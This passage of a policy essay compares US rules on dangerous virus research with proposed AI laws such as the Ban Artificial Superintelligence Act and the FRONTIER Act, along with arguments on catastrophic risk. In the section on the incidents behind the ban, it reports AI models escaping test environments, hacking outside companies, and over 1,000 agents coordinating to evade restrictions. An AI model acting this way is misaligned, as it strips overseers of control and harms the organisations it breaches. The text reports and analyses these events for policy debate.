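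It also missed some work that worried its critics. In one NIH-funded project in Wuhan, mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH said the experiment had not needed the special review, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. So reviewers never considered whether the benefits justified the risks.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It covered research funded by any federal agency, and required a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk before the most dangerous projects could go ahead. The policy again balanced risks against benefits, and was enforced mainly through conditions on federal funding.

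### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 funding ban

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 policy was due to start. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed officials to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with weak oversight. It also called for suspending such funding at home until a new policy was ready. Even so, Trump promised in the order to "balance" the prevention of catastrophe with readiness against biological threats and American leadership in biotechnology.

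Within two days, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to search their existing projects for dangerous work (Elliott, 2025). NIH and other agencies suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But scientists who study drug resistance often work with resistant bacteria, and the order's definition includes making a pathogen resistant to treatment.

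The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it to evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long argued for limits, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He notes that most of the seven outcomes resemble those in a 2004 report by a National Research Council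 committee, which recommended reviewing such experiments rather than banning them.

The policy's opening paragraph says nobody should do this research "in any circumstance", almost the wording of Article I. But it gives a different reason, that the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. Officials weighed the risks and benefits of the whole class of research before banning it, much as legislators can weigh the consequences of closing every nuclear plant before they vote.

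Officials also still weigh benefits against harms in individual cases. A footnote to the definition directs them to compare a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, with its possible harm to society. If they use that comparison to decide whether research counts as dangerous, a project's benefits can keep it outside the ban. FDA tried something similar when it argued that a dye with a trivial risk did not "induce cancer". The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because it conflicted with the statute, but the footnote is part of the policy itself.

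A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that might produce one of the seven outcomes. The researcher and the university must prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to avoid the forbidden outcome. An independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Agency heads can request a faster review in a declared emergency or for national security, if the potential benefits exceed the risks. A faster review does not exempt research that meets the definition of dangerous.

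The trigger can include harms well short of catastrophe, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or lost trade in an important farm product. The policy gives no number for a "substantial" risk. Huxiu reports that Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease.

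The existing suspension continues until agencies have published guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy's deadlines are 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, which would run to January 2027. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding.

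### What privately funded laboratories may still do

An institution that accepts federal life sciences money must look for dangerous research that others pay for and report it to the government every year. The policy encourages the institution to stop such work but does not clearly require it to. A company without federal money need not follow the policy, although ignoring it may hurt the company's chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Trump's order had called for a strategy on private research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any legislation the strategy needed. More than a year later, in November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that officials were still leaving the subject to a working group.

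A House bill introduced in July 2025 would write the order into law, making the funding rules harder for a later president to revoke (LegiPlex, *US Federal House Bill HB4729*, 2025). The bill would not by itself ban private experiments, since the order only asked officials to plan for those. NIH's proposed laboratory safety rules have the same limit. They would cover many more hazards than the current rules, but only at institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

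The select agent law applies to private laboratories. A company that wanted to work with the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, for example, would have to register and accept inspections. But the law allows registered laboratories to do such work under supervision, and it covers only listed agents, so an experiment that makes an unlisted virus more dangerous could fall outside it.

### Why weapons were banned and research was weighed

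By the time governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, some had decided that biological weapons were hardly worth having. Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. His advisers considered them unpredictable and of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer countries might copy them as a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The United States therefore gave up little by accepting an absolute ban. Officials valued atomic weapons far more, and Congress banned only private ones.

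In every policy on virus research, the US government has acknowledged that the work may help people. The experiments could reveal a dangerous mutation before it appears in nature, and vaccine makers sometimes need to alter the viruses they study. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the 2025 order but warned that it also endangered research needed to prepare for pandemics. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar objection to the 2026 policy. Critics of the riskiest experiments answer that safer methods would provide most of the same knowledge. That argument is strong for the ferret studies, but it has to be made separately for each experiment, so governments have kept returning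 to case-by-case review.

Dangerous research is also harder to define than a weapon. Laws can define a weapon by its purpose, because hardly anyone builds a bomb or fills a warhead with anthrax for a peaceful reason. Virologists nearly always have a peaceful purpose, so a rule against dangerous experiments has to describe their results, which scientists may not know in advance. A rule limited to likely results will miss unexpected ones, but extending it to every possible result will stop work on treatable diseases. Developers of advanced AI also generally intend to make something useful, so a law based on purpose would miss most of what worries supporters of a ban.

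These differences do not show that virus research deserves more lenient treatment than weapons. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were even roughly right, a single laboratory could do more harm than many weapons. But patients and scientists are among those who would lose from a research ban. They have a plausible case against one, and they can make it again whenever a new administration reviews the policy.

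### The Soviet programme and the problem of checking

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and within about two years created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a large part of its weapons programme. The Soviet government built most of the programme, the largest in history, after signing the treaty. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

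In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the official story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, provided better evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Later that year Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the arrangement broke down before they could inspect the main military sites.

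Without checks, obeying the ban also did less to reassure rivals. The United States had ended its own weapons programme, but Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were continuing in secret. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The concern about catching cheats is serious, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment.

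Verification therefore contributed little to the treaty's survival. Governments that obeyed it gave up weapons they did not much want, and the Soviet Union, which did want them, could stay in the treaty and make them anyway. Nuclear weapons are easier to police because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured and counted by inspectors.

The government learns about virus research mainly from grant applications. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must declare in writing whether their proposed work is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that it is neither. Officials therefore have more to check than the Convention's members ever had, but a private laboratory that never applies for federal money does not have to declare anything.

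## AI bills that ban and AI bills that balance

The 2026 policy on virus research applies to private laboratories mainly through federal grants. Private companies build the most powerful AI models largely with their own money, so Congress would need to pass a law that binds them directly. Members introduced two such bills in 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would prohibit a class of AI systems regardless of their benefits. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits exceed its catastrophic risk.

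Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the ban on 3 September and introduced it on 23 and 24 September. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

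### The incidents behind the ban

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped outside companies' test environments and got into the systems of three organisations. Meta said a mistake in setting up a test had given one of its models internet access, and the model hacked another company.

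Sanders and Casar base their case for a ban on the behavior of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. More than 1,000 of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The release also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to halt or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and it presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

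The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the models they already have. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because breaking into a company's servers falls far short of overthrowing a government, and a better-built test environment might have prevented some of the break-ins. The incidents do support controls on what developers do inside their laboratories before releasing a product, and both bills contain such controls.

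### What the ban would cover

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

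The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" could decide whether existing products are legal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people. Under the "match or exceed" definition, his remark would have come close to admitting that Astra was illegal, but under the "exceeds" definition, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra was better than people in most domains.

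Someone would still have to decide which domains count and whom to compare the model with. A model might beat the average adult on most written tests and still do most jobs worse than the people who hold them. The part about disempowering humanity is harder to apply because nobody can test it directly. An evaluator can measure how well a model hacks computers or persuades people, but must then guess whether those skills would be enough.

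The bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

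A trigger of this kind works much like the Delaney Clause, under which the FDA had to ban a dye it considered safe. A model that deceived once in an artificial test might count as having the "capacity" to deceive, no matter how rarely it deceived anyone in use. More models would meet the description as testing improved, just as better tests brought more additives under the Delaney Clause.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors can't easily deny this, because they gave the presence of those traits in current AI as the reason for the bill. Their best reply is that, according to the bill's summary, superintelligence itself would be destroyed, but dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, would only be removed, with a new federal agency supervising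 both. A company that could train the offending trait out of a model might therefore keep the model, though nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a trait as general as deception.

### The pause, the approvals and the penalties

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of models that take more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many by outside estimates, so the pause would cover some models that need less computation to train than a model already more than three years old. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs he expects from the technology.

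The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Its length would therefore depend on whether Congress funded the department and how quickly its officials worked. A president could undermine the ban by appointing a secretary to write lenient rules quickly, or prolong it by appointing one to write none.

Developers of permitted models would then have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. If the department did not act, the model would stay off the market, as with a reactor. The sponsors' summary describes rules "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment" but does not give a risk figure or mention cost. The Supreme Court read a statute's silence about cost as barring the regulator from considering it in *Whitman*, where the statute made health the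 test, but as allowing it in *Entergy*. A law that named only safety would look more like the statute in *Whitman*. The department would then have to decide how much safety is enough without a number from Congress, as the NRC does when it decides what protection is adequate.

The summary includes no way to get an exemption, so a company that wanted to build superintelligence, however beneficial, would have to persuade Congress to change the law. For the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, Congress created a committee that could exempt a dam.

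It is less clear whether the ban would bind the federal government. According to the summary, no "person or entity" could develop superintelligence, but courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. A ban that exempted the Pentagon would resemble the law on atomic weapons, which gives the government a monopoly, while one that covered it would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

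Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, a company would be forced to dissolve, its charter would be cancelled and its business would end permanently. The summary likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties start at 25 years, so adopting them outright would be much harsher than the 20-year maximum the sponsors cite.

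### How the FRONTIER Act weighs a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause. Their developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses.

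The assessor reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. The term predates the bill and is among the defined terms in the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

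A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

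This comparison includes every anticipated benefit of a model, but the only harms it includes are catastrophes. If a model helped criminals commit 100,000 small frauds worth $2 billion in total, the frauds would probably not count as one incident, so the loss would be excluded. Executive Order 12866, by contrast, directs agencies to count costs of every kind.

The bill also gives assessors little guidance on estimating benefits. To get a licence, an assessor must describe how it will judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, but not how it will forecast a model's benefits. The developer will know most about those benefits and will have a strong interest in a high estimate. To keep assessors independent of the industry, the bill requires them to disclose their funding and lets the Commerce Department revoke their licences. It also makes them immune from lawsuits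 over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

When an assessor finds a model's safeguards inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Section 5 of the bill penalises developers that refuse an assessment, withhold information or misrepresent their response, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. It does not forbid a developer to release the model anyway. A year of continuous violation would cost a company that only just qualifies as very large about 22 per cent of its annual revenue, but would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue less than 1 per cent.

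Section 8 is stronger. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. The order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer, and the Secretary does not have to identify a fix first. An assessor that finds such a risk in a model with inadequate safeguards must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also covers emergency shutdown.

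Before acting, the Secretary must make a finding about risk alone, so the trigger leaves out benefits even though the bill otherwise weighs them against harms. Benefits could still influence the decision, because the Secretary "may" act but is never required to.

The law also lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model that needs 10^26 operations today may need a tenth as many in a few years. It would then fall outside the law despite being just as dangerous.

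### One model under three tests

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. If all of that cost came from deaths, valued at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life, the disaster would kill about 70,000 people.

The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes the FRONTIER Act's test with $19 billion to spare. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, and would fail only if the chance exceeded 1 in 50. Two assessors could therefore disagree by a factor of ten about that chance and both approve the model.

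A regulator enforcing a cost-blind ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would refuse it, because the risk is 100 times the limit and the $20 billion is irrelevant. Suppose safeguards costing $5 billion would bring the risk down to the ceiling, reducing the expected loss by $990 million, about a fifth of their cost. A regulator enforcing the ceiling would still require them, but one comparing costs with benefits would not.

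The ban depends on neither figure. If the model exceeds human performance in most domains, it is illegal even with a one in a billion chance of disaster. If it is less capable but took more than 10^25 operations to train, it must wait for the pause to end and then seek approval. If it stays below that level and has none of the forbidden capabilities, neither the ban nor the pause applies, although it may be just as likely to cause a trillion-dollar disaster.

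The FRONTIER Act's test is also more lenient than ordinary cost-benefit balancing. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $500 million, so an agency trying to maximise net benefits would require it. But the Act's definition compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, and the model passes without the safeguard because its $20 billion in benefits already exceeds its $1 billion expected loss. The Commerce Department could demand such safeguards when it writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the definition itself does not require them, and it allows more valuable models to pose more risk.

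Approving models one at a time has the same weakness as licensing plants one at a time. If developers released 500 models like this one, each would pass, but together they would have about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one trillion-dollar disaster.

Balancing can also be very strict. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the loss would be about $114 quadrillion at the official value of a life. A benefit of $20 billion would then justify a risk of no more than about 1 in 5.7 million, far below the ceiling of 1 in 100,000. An assessor who put the chance of extinction at 1 in a million would have to reject the model, while one who put it at 1 in 10 million could approve it, and no test could show which estimate was right.

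The emergency power in section 8 might produce yet another result. Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might consider a 1 in 1,000 risk significant. A Secretary who likewise considered a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster "material" could suspend the original model, even though it easily passes the balancing test. Another Secretary could see the same estimate and do nothing, because the bill sets no number for "material".

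### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California legislators tried a standard between a fixed limit on risk and a weighing of total costs and benefits. SB 1047, which they passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against such a risk, close to the phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for reactors. After industry objected, the bill's sponsor changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care".

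In accident cases, American judges often explain "unreasonable" with a formula from a 1947 case, in which Judge Learned Hand held that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. On that reading, a developer would have to adopt the $100 million safeguard in the example, which the FRONTIER Act's test does not require, but would not have to spend $5 billion to meet the ceiling. However, SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable", and a court might have judged a risk to tens of thousands of strangers more severely than the formula implies.

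Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whatever they were used for, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the thresholds in both federal bills. Capability tests avoid this problem, but they are harder to apply before a developer has built the model.

New York's legislature used nearly the same standard in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and instead requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as a 2025 California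 law does. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislators passed would have let the state's attorney general ask a judge to decide whether the model in the example was too dangerous to release. The amended law instead requires the developer to describe how it assesses such dangers and to follow that description.

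The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would collect evidence before choosing any standard. It would create a federal programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that Congress could base later decisions on the results. Those results would help with the estimates that the other legal tests depend on, although a testing programme can measure a model's abilities much better than it can measure the probability of a disaster.

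### Bans on uses, and bans with an end

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright but no particular model, so a company may build a very capable model as long as nobody uses it in the banned ways. These include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

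Even Article 5 requires some balancing. It bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, but lets member states allow it for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Police must then consider how serious and how likely the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect people's rights. A judge or independent authority must normally approve the use in advance.

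The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models but does not ban the models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. This involves paperwork, testing and security measures, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill uses the same threshold to trigger a pause.

Some proposed bans include conditions for lifting them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions concern only safety and public support,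 so economic benefits, however large, would not satisfy them. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders and Casar bill, and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would also have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The treaty would restrict some research, because better training methods could make a model below the limit dangerous. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft provides for inspections, and its limits on chips have the same purpose as limits on uranium for nuclear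 weapons.

| Text | Computing threshold (operations) | Harm the text specifies |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers' treaty | 10^24 | No figure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | 10^25 | No figure |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 | No figure |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, costing over $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million |
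| RAISE Act as passed | 10^26, costing over $100 million | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion |

The texts that would stop development have the lowest thresholds and give no figure for harm. That makes sense if the aim is to keep everyone well away from a danger that nobody can measure, but such a limit also covers many models that would never have hurt anyone.

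British lawmakers have proposed a ban too. One of them warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bills.

### What supporters and critics say

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more powerful when their leaders admit to losing control of them. Some of those companies' employees agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

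Uribe's remark suggests why supporters prefer a ban to the FRONTIER Act's test. If the possible gains are as extreme as the possible losses, the assessor's guesses determine the result of comparing them. On responsibility, Casar said that letting companies follow voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Some people who share the sponsors' fears don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has urged the United States and China to reach an enforceable, verifiable agreement. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one and to use export controls to keep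 other countries from developing superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the approach more generally. In 2019 its analysts Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that governments that restrict AI because of hypothetical harms lose real benefits, and should instead deal with specific harms as they arise. That advice suits harms small enough to learn from, but it is much weaker for a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, which is the only kind the permanent ban is meant to prevent. Their objection applies better to the pause, which would also hold back models that nobody expects to be catastrophic.

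Donald Trump opposes restrictions on AI mainly because he sees it as a race with China. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He also said government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he thinks sounds better. If officials adopted that usage, a law against superintelligence would depend even more on how it defined the word.

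The administration's own policy is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials may learn about a model's dangers this way, but a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The order therefore imposes neither a ban nor a balancing test and leaves the decision to the developer.

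### Where the bills stand after the elections

Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the ban a priority if they won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Neither the ban nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

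The balancing approach has more bipartisan support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat whose office has published the text of Obernolte's bill, issued a revision on 19 November. In any new version, the definition of acceptable mitigation matters most to developers. If Congress replaced "outweigh" with a maximum level of risk, the same assessors and emergency orders would enforce a standard that ignores cost.

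## Whether catastrophic risk justifies limits on AI that ignore their cost

Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want Congress to forbid a class of AI systems without weighing their possible benefits. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have offered several reasons for treating extreme risks this way, mostly in writing about other subjects, such as justice and climate change. These reasons depend on different facts about AI, and some justify only measures much weaker than a ban.

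### Survival first, and choosing by the worst case

John Rawls made lexical ordering familiar to philosophers in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He ranked basic liberties above economic gains, so that a reasonably prosperous society may not give up liberty to become richer. One could argue similarly that, because people must survive to enjoy any other good, a society should secure its survival before it considers what AI could add to its income.

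The conclusion requires that every small change in the probability of extinction matter more than any gain in income, but the premises show only that extinction would be worse than any loss of income. People value their lives above their possessions, yet they accept a small risk of death to drive to the shops. Rawls doubted that a lexical order could be strictly correct in general, though he thought it a useful approximation in special conditions. He also warned that the first goal must make definite demands that people can meet, because otherwise they would never reach the second.

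For choices under deep uncertainty, Rawls discussed another rule, maximin, which tells people to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), took Rawls's conditions for using this rule and applied them to environmental threats. As a case for halting work on superintelligence, the argument would run:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes.
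2. People care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The alternatives include outcomes that people could hardly accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic, and not merely imaginable.
5. When all this is true, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome.
6. For superintelligence, that option is a halt.

Extinction satisfies the third condition if anything does. Anyone who argues from ignorance of the probability can't also rely on published estimates of the risk, although their range, from a few per cent to 75 per cent, makes the first condition seem easy to satisfy too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, calls even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.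 Someone who accepts that figure hardly needs maximin, because ordinary balancing already gives enormous weight to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

The second condition is more doubtful. A comfortable person in a rich country may not care much about becoming several times richer, but a patient with an incurable disease or a family without enough to eat could care a great deal about what advanced AI might provide.

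The fourth condition is also disputed. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that a superintelligent AI might be much stronger than humanity and misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). He argues that it would still have reasons for restraint, much as an autocrat who expects to stay in power taxes farmers rather than starving them. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival AI, and the AI gives no weight to future income. His argument assumes that people keep producing something the AI needs and cannot make more cheaply itself, which is doubtful if the AI does every job better than they do. Paying tribute to an AI forever might also count as an outcome people could hardly accept.

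The last premise may be false even if the first four are true. A world that halts AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent. If the worst outcome is equally bad either way, maximin gives no reason to halt AI.

Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under Barack Obama, considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation because it tends to make people worse off. In *Maximin* (2020) he finds it more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities. He adds that new technologies may offer "miracles", a small or unknown chance of enormous gains, and he thinks maximin is harder to justify when precaution would sacrifice them. AI developers promise gains of this kind. So on Sunstein's account, a regulator has to consider the cost of limiting AI before deciding whether to use maximin, which ignores that cost.

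### Weitzman's fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman used cost-benefit analysis to show that, under certain assumptions, there is no limit to what society should pay to reduce a catastrophic risk.

He assumes that the distribution of possible losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. This can happen when people have to infer the spread of outcomes from limited data. He also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

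Suppose a disaster of size *z* cuts consumption to *e*^(−*z*) of its normal level. Under a utility function that economists often use, an extra dollar is then worth *e*^(2*z*) times as much as usual. If the probability of such a disaster falls in proportion to 1/*z*^4, doubling *z* from 10 to 20 makes the disaster 16 times less likely but makes an extra dollar about 485 million times more valuable. Multiplying the probability of each disaster by the value of an extra dollar in it, then adding up the results, gives an infinite total. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the probabilities eventually fall faster than the values rise, so the total is finite.

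In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus objected that the second assumption implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin, which they plainly would not. Weitzman recognised that putting a finite value on survival removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen.

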